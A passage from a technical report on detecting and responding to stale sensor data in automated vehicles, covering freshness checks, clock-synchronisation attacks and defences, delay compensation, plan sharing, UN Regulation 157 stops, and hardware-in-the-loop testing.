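Each message can include the lowest two bits of the reset counter. The receiver uses them to find a matching value within two steps of the latest reset counter it knows. If the message is three or more steps old, the receiver reconstructs the wrong value and the authentication code check fails. With a reset counter that rises once a second, a message delayed by two seconds could still pass, but one delayed by three seconds or more would not. This limit holds only if the master computer's messages arrive promptly. If they are delayed by the same amount,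 the receiver's reset counter is also out of date and the late message passes.

Using a timestamp as the freshness value can limit delay more tightly, provided the receiver compares it with its own clock as well as checking that it has increased. An attacker without the key can't replace the timestamp without invalidating the message authentication code.

Authentication can't detect old data that the genuine sender puts in a new message. If a camera repeats an image while its message counter keeps increasing, every message still carries a correct authentication code. Detecting the repeat requires checking the image itself, for example with the identical-frame test described earlier.

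The table compares the checks for the four kinds of stale data, assuming that the timeout and counter checks run regularly and the age check runs whenever the receiver uses the data.

| Kind of stale data | Arrival timeout | Maximum age by timestamp | Sequence counter | Authentication with a freshness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New messages stop arriving | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it | Has nothing to check |
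| Messages keep arriving with the same old measurement | Misses it | Detects it if the original timestamp is kept | Detects a repeated message, but not old data under a new count | Rejects a repeated message, but accepts old data that the sender authenticates again |
| Genuine messages arrive late but in order | Detects only a sudden start | Detects it | Detects only a sudden start | Misses it with a simple counter; can detect it with a timestamp |
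| Old data has a new timestamp | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if the old count is kept | Rejects it if someone without the key changed the timestamp, but accepts it if the sender did |

An arrival timeout and a maximum-age check together detect missing and late messages. Authentication makes it harder for an attacker to defeat the age check with a false timestamp. Even all four checks do not detect old data that the sender itself presents as new.

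### What open driving software checks

An older experiment with openpilot, the driver-assistance software, shows that detecting missing data is not enough to keep a car safe. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) tested version 0.4.2 in a simulator, with a car following another at an initial 60 miles an hour. They introduced faults at random times or in situations that a safety analysis had identified as dangerous, such as when the car was too close to the one ahead and getting closer.

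A hazard here means that the car got too close to the one ahead, left its lane or stopped for no reason. The table gives the number of runs with a hazard, out of those in which the fault took effect.

| Fault | Dangerous situations | Random times |
|---|---|---|
| Camera data withheld | 12 of 18 | 6 of 20 |
| Radar data withheld | 9 of 19 | 4 of 20 |
| Random errors in the lane positions | 539 of 540 | 470 of 600 |

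The software detected missing data, displaying "Model Error" when the camera data was unavailable and "CAN Error" when the radar data was. But it then stopped controlling the car without slowing it down, so safety depended on how quickly the driver took over.

Across all the faults in the study, the first alert came on average 2.7 to 6.1 seconds before the hazard, depending on the driving scenario. Rubaiyat and colleagues compare this with drivers' average reaction time to a visual warning, which is about 1.8 seconds. But the software gave no alert for 30.5% of the hazards caused by faults in dangerous situations.

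Few runs had missing data, and the researchers used their own lane-detection program because openpilot's was not public. The software they tested is now eight years old. Still, the results fit the lane-keeping tests described earlier, in which missing data did less harm than wrong data that looked current.

More recent versions of openpilot run more checks. The code published in 2025 treated a stream as alive until ten of its normal intervals had passed without a message. For the driving model, which produces results 20 times a second, that is half a second. The software also checked each stream's rate and a flag that the sender uses to mark its data as valid. The program that runs the driving model used camera frame numbers to count missing images. These checks detect missing and slow data, but not a camera that sends the same image under new frame numbers.

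Autoware's stream monitor reports a timeout after 1.0 seconds by default, or ten missed frames for a LiDAR running at 10 frames a second. That uses up the whole safe freeze in the easier braking example and far exceeds it in the harder one. A developer can shorten the limit, but the monitor measures arrivals, so delayed or repeated frames that arrive at the normal rate still pass. Autoware runs on ROS 2, which doesn't enforce authentication by default, as Shahriar and colleagues point out. Unless the developer enables authentication, the replay attack described earlier remains possible.

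Apollo's controller includes a maximum-age check, which compares the timestamps on the vehicle's position, the vehicle's status and the planned path with the current time and reports an error if any of them is too old. A developer can turn the check off. The planner writes a new timestamp when it publishes a path, so a path with a recent timestamp can still be based on old sensor data. Apollo's message format also has separate fields for the original camera, LiDAR and radar timestamps. If every program between the sensors and the controller fills them in, the controller could also check the age of the measurements behind a path.

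## When the clock or the timestamp is false

A maximum-age check can fail if either the message's timestamp or the receiver's clock is wrong. Suppose the sensor's clock was ahead of true time by e_S when it stamped the message, and the receiver's clock is ahead by e_R when it runs the check. Then

measured age = true age + e_R − e_S.

An error that all the car's clocks share, such as every clock being an hour fast, doesn't change the computed age of a frame. But if only the sensor's clock is half a second fast, a frame that is 0.6 seconds old appears to be 0.1 seconds old and passes the 300-millisecond limit used earlier. If the sensor's clock is half a second slow, the receiver rejects every fresh frame, which has the same effect as a denial-of-service attack.

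### How a car's computers share time

Each computer keeps time with a quartz oscillator, and no two run at exactly the same speed. An oscillator with an error of 100 parts per million gains or loses 0.36 seconds an hour, so the computers have to keep correcting their clocks to match a common one.

On Ethernet, they can do this with the Precision Time Protocol (PTP). Samp, Sertbaş Bülbül and Fischer (2026) describe the version used in cars, generalized PTP (gPTP), in *On the Impact of gPTP Time Synchronization Attacks on Time-Sensitive Networks*. Devices announce the quality of their clocks, and the best one becomes the network's master clock. The master regularly sends a Sync message, then a Follow_Up message with the exact time the Sync left. Neighbouring devices also exchange messages to measure the delay on the link between them. A receiver adds this delay to the master's time and corrects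 its own clock. Network hardware records the departure and arrival times, which avoids software delays and keeps the clocks within a microsecond of each other.

The basic protocol doesn't authenticate any of these messages, so a device on the network can falsely claim to have the best clock, or impersonate the master and send false times. A 2024 amendment adds a standby master in case the first one fails, but Samp and colleagues point out that it doesn't protect against deliberate attacks.

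AUTOSAR's *Specification of Time Synchronization over Ethernet* (2025) leaves out the election and the announcements, so an attacker can't take over by advertising a better clock. Since 2022, it has also supported secured time messages, which carry a freshness value and an authentication code.

### What a false clock did to sensor fusion

Shahriar and colleagues tested a clock attack on an automotive Ethernet network of four Raspberry Pi computers. One replayed camera images from KITTI, another replayed the matching LiDAR scans, and a third paired them by timestamp. The fourth, which sent no sensor data, took over as master clock and repeatedly set the shared time back by a fraction of a second.

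Each time, the sensor programs stopped publishing until their clocks caught up, because the researchers' ROS 2 setup didn't allow a message with an earlier timestamp than the last one. The camera and LiDAR computers recovered at different times, so a new frame from one could be paired with an old frame from the other.

For example, suppose the last LiDAR scan before a jump has a capture time and timestamp of 10.00 seconds. The clocks then go back half a second. The camera pauses and captures its next image at a true time of 10.51 seconds, but stamps it 10.01. The timestamps differ by 0.01 seconds, so the fusion program accepts the pair, although the true gap is 0.51 seconds. An age check wouldn't reject the old scan, because the receiver's clock has also gone back and the scan appears only 0.01 seconds old.

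During the experiment's five seconds of normal operation, the true gap between paired frames and their age at fusion both stayed within the 0.1-second tolerance. Both spiked during the five seconds under attack. This confirms that the attack works on real network hardware, but such a short test with replayed data doesn't show how often it would cause a dangerous error in a car.

The pauses could also reveal the attack, because a receiver that times arrivals with an independent clock would detect both streams stopping together. A smaller jump would cause a shorter pause, which looks more like ordinary frame loss, but it would also create a smaller mismatch.

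### False timestamps when the shared clock is right

In another of Shahriar and colleagues' experiments, the shared clock was correct and the LiDAR's computer kept sending current scans, but it gave them timestamps that jumped several seconds ahead. The fusion program then paired camera images with the wrong scans, because a scan waiting in the queue could match an image taken seconds later.

The measured age is negative in this case, so the receiver can catch it by rejecting any timestamp further ahead of its own clock than normal clock error allows. This check wouldn't catch an old frame stamped with the current time.

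The operating system can also produce false timestamps. *Breaking Precision Time* (2025) describes attacks that run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and add a constant error, a gradual drift or random variation to the computer's clock. The time messages on the network stay intact. According to the paper, nearly all existing PTP defences assume that the computer's own timekeeping is sound.

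In the Autoware replay attack described earlier, an impostor put new timestamps on recorded scans, and the middleware, the software that carries messages between programs, accepted them. The shared clock and the real sensors' timestamps were correct, so a better clock would not have prevented the attack.

| What is false | Defences that help | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The shared clock | Authenticated time messages, comparison of network paths, independent clocks | Attackers may control the master clock or every path |
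| The sensor's timestamp | A hardware timestamp signed at the sensor, rejection of future timestamps | The sensor's own clock may be wrong |
| A new timestamp that an impostor puts on an old message | Authenticated middleware, a timestamp signed at the sensor | An attacker may take over a program with permission to send |

### Why authentication doesn't expose a delayed time message

An authentication code shows that a time message came from the master and that nobody changed it, but not how long the message took to arrive. The receiver needs to know that delay to set its clock.

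Finkenzeller, Butowski and colleagues (2024), in *PTPsec*, explain the problem using a common form of PTP. The master sends a message at t₁, and the receiver gets it at t₂. The receiver sends one back at t₃, and the master gets it at t₄. The receiver calculates its clock error as

θ = [(t₂ − t₁) − (t₄ − t₃)] / 2.

This formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If the clocks agree and each direction takes 10 microseconds, both differences are 10 and the calculated error is zero. If an attacker delays only the master's message by 500 microseconds, the first difference becomes 510. The receiver then calculates an error of 250 microseconds and sets its clock back by that amount, although the clock was correct.

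At the next exchange, both differences are 260 microseconds, so the receiver calculates and reports zero error although its clock is 250 microseconds slow. When the researchers tested this on their hardware, a 500-microsecond delay also shifted the clock by 250 microseconds while the reported error stayed at zero. This could occur even if every message carried a valid authentication code.

Encryption doesn't solve the problem either. Annessi, Fabini and colleagues showed in *Encryption is Futile* (2018) that an attacker can use statistical patterns in encrypted traffic to work out which messages to delay.

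gPTP measures the link delay with messages other than Sync. If an attacker delays only the Sync message, the calculated clock error changes by the full delay, while the measured link delay stays the same.

### How large a clock error has to be

A 250-microsecond clock error hardly affects an age check. At 40 miles an hour, a vehicle travels less than 5 millimetres in that time. To hide half a second of age, an attacker needs an error two thousand times as large, and a sudden jump of that size is easy to detect with an independent clock.

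Much smaller clock errors can still delay sensor data, because some in-vehicle networks use the shared clock to schedule traffic. Samp and colleagues simulated attacks on 300 networks and found that false offsets of up to 5 microseconds per message could add up to a clock error of 116.7 microseconds within one second. More than 80% of the data streams then missed their delivery deadlines, even with a 10% tolerance.

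The scheduling method they tested depends only indirectly on the shared clock, and they expect methods with fixed time slots to be more sensitive. The simulated networks had random and other general layouts, so the 80% figure doesn't predict what would happen in a particular car. But the simulations show how an attack on the clock could delay sensor data without tampering with the sensor messages.

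### Comparing two network paths

PTPsec detects a one-way delay by using a second path between the master and the receiver. It takes one measurement out along the normal path and back along the second, and another around the loop in the opposite direction. Each measurement excludes the time a message spends inside a device. Each time difference uses readings from only one clock, so the two clocks don't have to agree.

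Suppose each path in the example normally takes 10 microseconds in either direction. Holding the master's message for 500 microseconds makes one loop take 520 microseconds, while the other takes 20. The receiver subtracts half of the 500-microsecond difference, or 250 microseconds, from its calculated clock error and no longer follows the false time.

Finkenzeller and colleagues detected the delay in all three of their experiments, including one in which the delay grew by only 1.25 microseconds per second. The measurement followed the attack within five steps, or about five seconds, because they synchronised once a second. They also showed that the correction removed the clock error caused by a constant delay.

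The method needs at least one extra path that shares no link with the normal one and has equal delays in both directions. An attacker who controls both paths can slow the two loops equally and hide the attack. Each extra path adds four messages to the usual four in every synchronisation cycle.

Wiring may be the larger cost in a car. Some time-sensitive networks already have redundant paths, but a camera with only one cable would need another. Finkenzeller, Fucks and colleagues (2025) extended PTPsec with software that finds redundant paths and recommends new links (*Securing the Precision Time Protocol with SDN-enabled Cyclic Path Asymmetry Analysis*). They report detecting and correcting every attack they tested, in simulation and on hardware.

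### What authenticated time costs

Authentication is still worth having because it stops outsiders from forging time messages. The 2019 version of the PTP standard defines a field for an authentication code but does not specify how devices get their keys. The draft internet standard *NTS4PTP* (2025) addresses this gap.

Checking the codes takes time. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) cites an experiment in which authentication in software added at least 70 microseconds of delay. In another, the clock error had a standard deviation of 118 to 571 nanoseconds per network hop.

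The loss of accuracy is avoidable. Zhang, Pisanti and colleagues (2026), in *Tick-Tock on the Open Fronthaul*, tested authenticated PTP on Linux computers imitating part of a mobile phone network, with network cards that timestamp messages in hardware. PTP with shared-key authentication kept time about as accurately as unprotected PTP. The authentication added 26 to 42 bytes to each message and used less than 1% of the processor's capacity.

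If devices share a key, an attacker who steals it from one of them can forge time messages for the whole group. The researchers therefore also tested a scheme in which the sender reveals each key only after it has stopped using that key, so a key stolen from a receiver can't be used to forge later messages. But receivers that waited for the key before using a time message corrected their clocks with stale data, and the error grew about a millionfold.

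Their solution was to apply each correction immediately, check it when the key arrived, and undo it if the check failed. This restored normal accuracy. They acknowledge that authentication alone doesn't prevent a delayed but genuine message from disturbing the clock.

Even a timing error of 70 microseconds is negligible when checking the age of sensor data, because LiDAR frames are 100 milliseconds apart. The loss of accuracy matters mainly for network scheduling. For a carmaker, managing keys across many computers is probably the harder problem.

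### Independent clocks

If an attacker controls the legitimate master clock, the false time it sends carries a valid authentication code, so the receiver can detect the error only by comparing that time with another source.

Shahriar and colleagues recommend combining PTP with satellite time and local hardware clocks. With two sources, a receiver can detect a disagreement but may not be able to identify the wrong one. With three, it can use the middle value, which a single false source can't push outside the range of the other two. However, tunnels block the satellite signal, and attackers can jam or imitate it.

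A simpler safeguard is a local clock that only counts upwards, called a monotonic clock, which most operating systems provide. The receiver can compare how far the shared clock and the local clock have advanced since the last check. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, the shared clock went backwards, but a local monotonic clock would have kept advancing.

Slow changes are harder to catch. If the receiver tolerates a difference of 100 parts per million, an attacker who stays within that limit needs 50 minutes to build up an error of 300 milliseconds. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Time Synchronization* (2025) added limit checks on rate correction, which speeds up or slows down a clock to follow the shared time. The comparison works only if the local clock does not follow the same corrections, and some monotonic clocks do follow them.

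A local clock also can't replace the shared one. Monotonic clocks on different computers usually start from different points, so a receiver can use its own clock to measure the time between messages, but not to calculate a frame's age from the sensor's timestamp.

### Signing the timestamp at the sensor

Shahriar and colleagues also recommend hardware timestamps with cryptographic signatures, though they didn't test them. The sensor hardware would record the capture time and sign it together with the image or point cloud. The signature has to cover both, because otherwise an attacker could attach a new timestamp to an old frame. A program that handles the frame later could still repeat it, but couldn't change its timestamp without invalidating the signature.

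Having the sensor sign its timestamps protects against a compromised driver program only if that program can't use the signing key or change the hardware clock. Each sensor would need its own protected key and enough computing power to process every frame. If the hardware clock follows a false shared clock, the sensor will sign the wrong time.

Authenticated middleware is easier to add, because ROS 2 already has optional security features that can stop programs without the right credentials from publishing LiDAR data. But if an attacker takes over the LiDAR driver, the middleware will accept old scans from it. A signature made inside the sensor would still show when the sensor captured them.

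## What the vehicle should do once data is known to be old

Once a freshness check finds old data, the vehicle can correct for the delay, drive more cautiously, ignore the sensor, or stop. The table shows how these responses might apply to the LiDAR in the running example, whose newest data is normally 50 to 150 milliseconds old. The ages in the table are illustrative, because safe limits depend on the vehicle's speed, the traffic and the other sensors.

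| Response | When to use it | What the vehicle needs to know | When it becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the delay | Up to about 0.3 seconds | The true age of the data and how things were moving | Another road user changes speed or direction after the measurement |
| Drive more cautiously | From about 0.3 seconds | How much room is left if the car ahead has braked since the measurement | The data stays old for longer than the extra room allows |
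| Stop using the sensor | When the other sensors do better without it | Which sensor is stale, and whether the others are fresh | The other sensors can't detect the same hazards |
| Stop the vehicle | When the other sensors can't replace the stale one for long | Where it can stop, and whether it can get there | It stops in a traffic lane or brakes hard in front of other traffic |

### Correcting for a known delay

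A vehicle can predict its own motion well over a short time because its software records the commands it sends. Suppose a car measures its position while travelling at 20 metres a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, and its next command takes effect 0.3 seconds later. By then the car will be 5.8 metres further on and travelling at 18.8 metres a second. The controller should plan from this predicted state instead of the measured one.

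Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2022), in *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving and Racing*, built a controller that compensates for a varying delay. It uses recent calculation times to predict how long the next calculation will take, then adds a margin for their variation and the fixed time needed to process a command. It plans from the state predicted for the end of that total delay.

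When an opponent suddenly braked in front of the car in a simulated race, the car hit it without the correction but avoided it with the correction. On a lap without opponents, the uncorrected car struck the edge of the track once, while the corrected car stayed on the track. These were single demonstrations, and the delays came from computing and steering, not from an attack.

The correction is only as accurate as the delay estimate. If a clock error makes data look half a second older than it is, a car travelling at 20 metres a second will plan from a point 10 metres too far ahead. Other road users' movements are also harder to predict than the vehicle's own, because the vehicle has no record of their commands.

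### Sharing plans as well as positions

Connected vehicles can partly solve this problem by sending one another their plans. Gupta, Ard and colleagues tested this idea in *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026), using a real electric car on a 230-metre test lane. The car followed a vehicle that existed only in a traffic simulator, and in half of the scenarios a second simulated vehicle followed the real car.

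Messages about the leader travelled from the simulator to a roadside radio unit and then to the car's radio. The researchers flooded the roadside unit with traffic and found that reasonably severe attacks delayed messages by 100 to 2,000 milliseconds. They used these measurements to set the delays in the driving trials. The messages were genuine and had correct timestamps, and all the clocks followed GPS time.

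The researchers compared three controllers. The first received only the leader's present position, speed and acceleration, and assumed that the acceleration would stay the same. The second received the leader's planned motion for the next 16 seconds, in 32 steps of half a second, and treated the plan as if the leader had just sent it. The third received the same plan but used the timestamp to skip the part that had already passed:

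γ = int(|t_now − t_sent| / Δt)

p = i + γ.

Here Δt is the length of a step, γ is the delay in whole steps, and p is the plan entry that the controller uses for i steps ahead. With half-second steps, a 2-second delay gives γ = 4, so the controller starts at the fifth entry. If the plan runs out, the controller assumes the leader has stopped where the plan ends.

Suppose the leader is travelling at 10 metres per second and plans to hold that speed for one second, then brake at 3 metres per second squared. Its message arrives two seconds late. The table shows where each controller places the leader, measured from the leader's position when it sent the message.

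| Controller's information | Leader now | Leader in 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| True motion | 18.5 m, at 7 m/s | 26.7 m, stopped |
| Present status only | 0 m, at 10 m/s | 40 m, at 10 m/s |
| Plan, not corrected for delay | 0 m, at 10 m/s | 26.5 m, at 1 m/s |
| Plan, corrected for delay | 18.5 m, at 7 m/s | 26.7 m, stopped |

The old position makes the leader look closer than it is, which is a fairly safe error. The old speed is more dangerous, because it makes the first controller predict that the leader will be 13 metres further ahead than it will be. The uncorrected plan already includes the braking, so it is nearly right even though it is two seconds old.

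The trials covered 13 combinations of delay and starting time with two vehicles, and the same 13 with three. The table shows the range of changes relative to each controller's performance without an attack. The errors and gaps are root-mean-square values, which are averages that give more weight to large values.

| Result | Status only | Plan | Plan, corrected for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in speed error | −9.3% to +92.9% | +0.01% to +4.8% | −14.8% to +1.3% |
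| Change in gap | −44.4% to −2.9% | −0.3% to +2.7% | −21.9% to +0.03% |
| Change in control effort | +12.6% to +101.6% | +2.5% to +76.0% | +9.0% to +109.4% |
| Trials with a collision | 7 with two vehicles, 7 with three | None | None |

The status-only controller had collisions at delays above about one second. Sharing the plan prevented all of them, with or without a correction for delay. Gupta and colleagues describe the corrected version as more cautious, but its gap shrank by up to 21.9%, while the uncorrected version's gap hardly changed. The corrected version also needed more control effort. The trials are therefore good evidence for sharing plans but weak evidence for correcting them for delay.

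The researchers didn't test what happens if the leader departs from its plan. Suppose the leader sends a plan to keep a steady speed, then brakes hard for a pedestrian, and the new plan reaches the follower two seconds late. Until then, the old plan is as misleading as the old speed. If the leader brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it would be 8 metres short of its planned position after two seconds, the same extrapolation error as before. The follower would need its own radar or camera to notice the braking before the new plan arrives.

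Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this risk, along with lost messages and delays longer than the plan. They tested only car following, with no lane changes or junctions.

### Training perception on old data

Perception software can also learn to use late data. Fan and colleagues at the robotaxi company Zoox modified a model that detects objects from camera, LiDAR and radar data. They gave it the time difference between the camera image and each LiDAR or radar point. The software had already corrected the points for the vehicle's own movement (ego-motion compensation), which is much harder to do with image pixels.

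They also trained the model on simulated staleness. In a small share of the training data, they shifted the camera's capture time by a random amount of up to 0.1 seconds and used the nearest image, which could be one frame too old or too new. They did much the same with the radar. They chose this range because, in a 30-minute recording from a busy scene, the sensors were no more than about one frame out of step. About one stale example for every hundred normal ones worked best, while one for every five reduced accuracy even on synchronised data.

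The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Training and test data | Cyclists and motorcyclists | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, synchronised data | 32.1 | 52.8 | 28.2 |
| Normal training, camera 100 ms late | 14.1 | 36.6 | 6.3 |
| Stale-data training, synchronised data | 30.8 | 52.4 | 28.5 |
| Stale-data training, camera 100 ms late | 32.1 | 52.1 | 26.8 |
| Normal training, camera data dropped | 30.9 | 52.9 | 30.1 |

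Training on stale data recovered almost all the lost accuracy. Both models received the time differences, so these alone didn't protect the normally trained model. The study doesn't show whether training on stale data would work without them.

The published scores cover only a camera that is exactly one frame late, which is within the range the model trained on. They don't measure how the model handles a one-second freeze or an old frame with a new timestamp.

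### Driving more cautiously

A longer gap lets a vehicle tolerate a longer freeze. In the earlier braking example, with half a second of other delays, the longest safe freeze was 1.0 seconds for a gap of 45 metres and would be 2.0 seconds for a gap of 75 metres.

But opening that gap takes time. A follower that slows at 2 metres per second squared while the leader keeps its speed needs about 5.5 seconds to fall back 30 metres. A vehicle should therefore increase its gap when frames go missing more often, before a long freeze occurs.

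Gentle braking can still help during a freeze. Suppose the leader brakes hard just as the data freezes, and the follower's software raises an alarm 0.3 seconds later. Half a second after that, the follower starts to slow at 2 metres per second squared, and it brakes fully once it has reacted to fresh data. This raises the longest safe freeze from 1.0 to about 1.4 seconds. If the alarm was caused by a brief loss of frames, the car has lost little speed, so it can respond this way fairly often without endangering the traffic behind.

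The vehicle should also put off manoeuvres that are hard to undo, such as overtaking or turning across traffic. If it is already crossing the oncoming lane when the data freezes, finishing the turn may be safer than stopping.

### Dropping a stale sensor

In Fan and colleagues' tests, the specially trained model performed about as well without the camera as with a late image. Without the camera, it was slightly better at detecting cars, better with pedestrians and slightly worse with cyclists. It could work without the camera because its training included examples with one sensor's data missing. Dropping the LiDAR reduced accuracy much more.

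They recommend using stale data up to a limit, such as 150 milliseconds, and dropping the sensor beyond it. But they didn't measure where the limit should be. Their scores give little reason to keep an old camera image at all, though a higher limit might be justified for the LiDAR.

The vehicle has to know which sensor is at fault before it can drop the right one. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2024) describes DeLorean, a system that identifies the suspect sensors on drones and small ground vehicles. When an attack detector raises an alarm, DeLorean looks for unusually large changes in the position, speed and other quantities that each sensor helps to measure. It then isolates the suspect sensors, keeps the healthy ones in use, and estimates the missing values from a record made before the attack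 and a model of how the vehicle moves.

In simulations with one type of sensor under attack, DeLorean completed all its missions, which took 2.4% longer than normal. A recovery method that ignores every sensor after an alarm completed 90% of its missions, which took 14.5% longer than normal. When the attack affected all five sensor types, DeLorean had no healthy sensor left to use, and both methods completed 82%.

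These tests added false values to the measurements and excluded attacks on communication channels. DeLorean's diagnosis would probably miss a frozen sensor, because it relies on large changes and a frozen value doesn't change. A freshness check could identify the stale sensor instead, and the vehicle could then estimate the missing values as DeLorean does. The vehicles in these tests also had no obstacles to avoid. An estimate from past motion can replace a drone's position reading for a while, but it can't reveal a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road.

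### What UN Regulation 157 requires after a sensor failure

If the remaining sensors aren't good enough to continue, an automated vehicle needs to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for this in automated lane keeping at up to 130 kilometres an hour. The regulation applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic, and it requires a driver to be available to take over.

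The system must continuously check itself for failures. If a failure prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements, it must immediately prompt the driver to take over. It must keep driving in the meantime, and it may slow down but is normally not allowed to stop. By contrast, the old version of openpilot described earlier gave up control as soon as it displayed its error message.

If the driver doesn't respond, the minimal risk manoeuvre may begin no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure it may begin at once, but the failure of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also makes driving unsafe. The vehicle should normally decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared, with its hazard lights on.

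At 130 kilometres an hour, a vehicle travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at the maximum normal rate. It therefore has to drive safely for 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after the request. Correcting old data cannot cover a gap that long, so a vehicle that loses an essential sensor needs other sensors to take over.

The vehicle must stop in the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. A system may operate above 60 kilometres an hour only if it can change lanes while coming to a stop. If a failure prevents it from changing lanes safely, it must stay in its lane and stop there. After stopping, the vehicle may not move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system without restarting the engine.

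Rules for driverless vehicles are still being adopted. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. The United Nations (2026) received the draft of one of these regulations on July 28, which will be considered adopted unless objections block it within six months.

### When the attacker wants the vehicle to stop

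If a vehicle stops after every alarm, an attacker can stop it by briefly interrupting a sensor, and could choose to do so on a bridge or in a tunnel. Ordinary faults would stop the vehicle too. In the earlier example of frames lost in bursts, an alarm set to go off after three missing frames did so 46 times an hour.

Dash and colleagues make a similar argument about drones. Many drones land automatically after a failure, but landing after an attack may put them on dangerous ground or in the attacker's hands. False alarms can also start recovery unnecessarily. When light wind set off false alarms in simulated flights, this happened in 15% to 20% of flights for recovery methods without DeLorean's second check, compared with 5% for DeLorean.

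One answer is redundancy. If a radar and a camera can each detect the car ahead, an attacker has to interrupt both to force a stop. This works only if the sensors don't share a weak point. A flood that overloads one computer can interrupt every sensor connected to it, and a false master clock can make all their data look old.

The vehicle can also brake gently and continue briefly on predictions to see whether the data returns. In the braking example, it can do this for about 1.4 seconds at most. An attacker could exploit this by repeatedly interrupting the data for slightly less than the limit. The software should therefore count recent interruptions and require several fresh frames in a row before it returns to normal driving.

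If the vehicle has to stop, leaving the traffic lane reduces the danger to everyone. But changing lanes requires fresh data from the side and rear. If the rear sensors detect no vehicle, Regulation 157 requires the system to assume that a fast one is approaching at the limit of their range. This protects against a vehicle just beyond that range, but if the rear data froze while the lane was empty, a real vehicle could be much closer.

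These measures make a forced stop harder to cause and less dangerous, but they can't rule it out. An attacker who only wants to disrupt traffic may be satisfied with a car on the hard shoulder, particularly if someone then has to restart it. Stopping there is still safer than driving on without the sensors the car needs.

### Testing the response

Engineers can test these responses on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which runs the driving software on the kind of computer a vehicle would use while a simulator supplies sensor data and traffic. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) used a rig that can add timed delays to sensor streams. If a delay was too long for the perception software to accept, the rig treated the frame as lost.

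The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded in tests engineers wrote by hand, with different shares of camera frames missing. The driving software had separate programs for perception, planning and control, and its cameras ran at 10 frames a second.

| Manoeuvre | 1% missing | 2% missing | 5% missing | 10% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
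| Driving round a large curve | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Overtaking | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 |

Losing one frame in ten hardly affected following but made nearly half of the overtaking runs fail. This supports putting off overtaking when frames start to go missing, even if the vehicle can safely stay in its lane. The figures don't show how long a freeze the software could tolerate, because ten single frames lost over ten seconds are very different from ten lost in a row.

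FaultGene is a language model that writes such tests from a normal driving scenario and a description of the fault. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that it cuts preparation time for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. For the same driving software, 96% of its test programs compiled, and 93% of those ran successfully. The generated tests ranked manoeuvres in the same order as the handwritten tests. However, with 10% of frames missing, they gave overtaking a success rate of 62.3% instead of 54.6%, which made the software look safer than it was.

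FaultGene doesn't yet use timing measurements from the rig when it writes a test, though the researchers plan to add them. This omission matters for stale data because the harm from a freeze depends heavily on when it begins.
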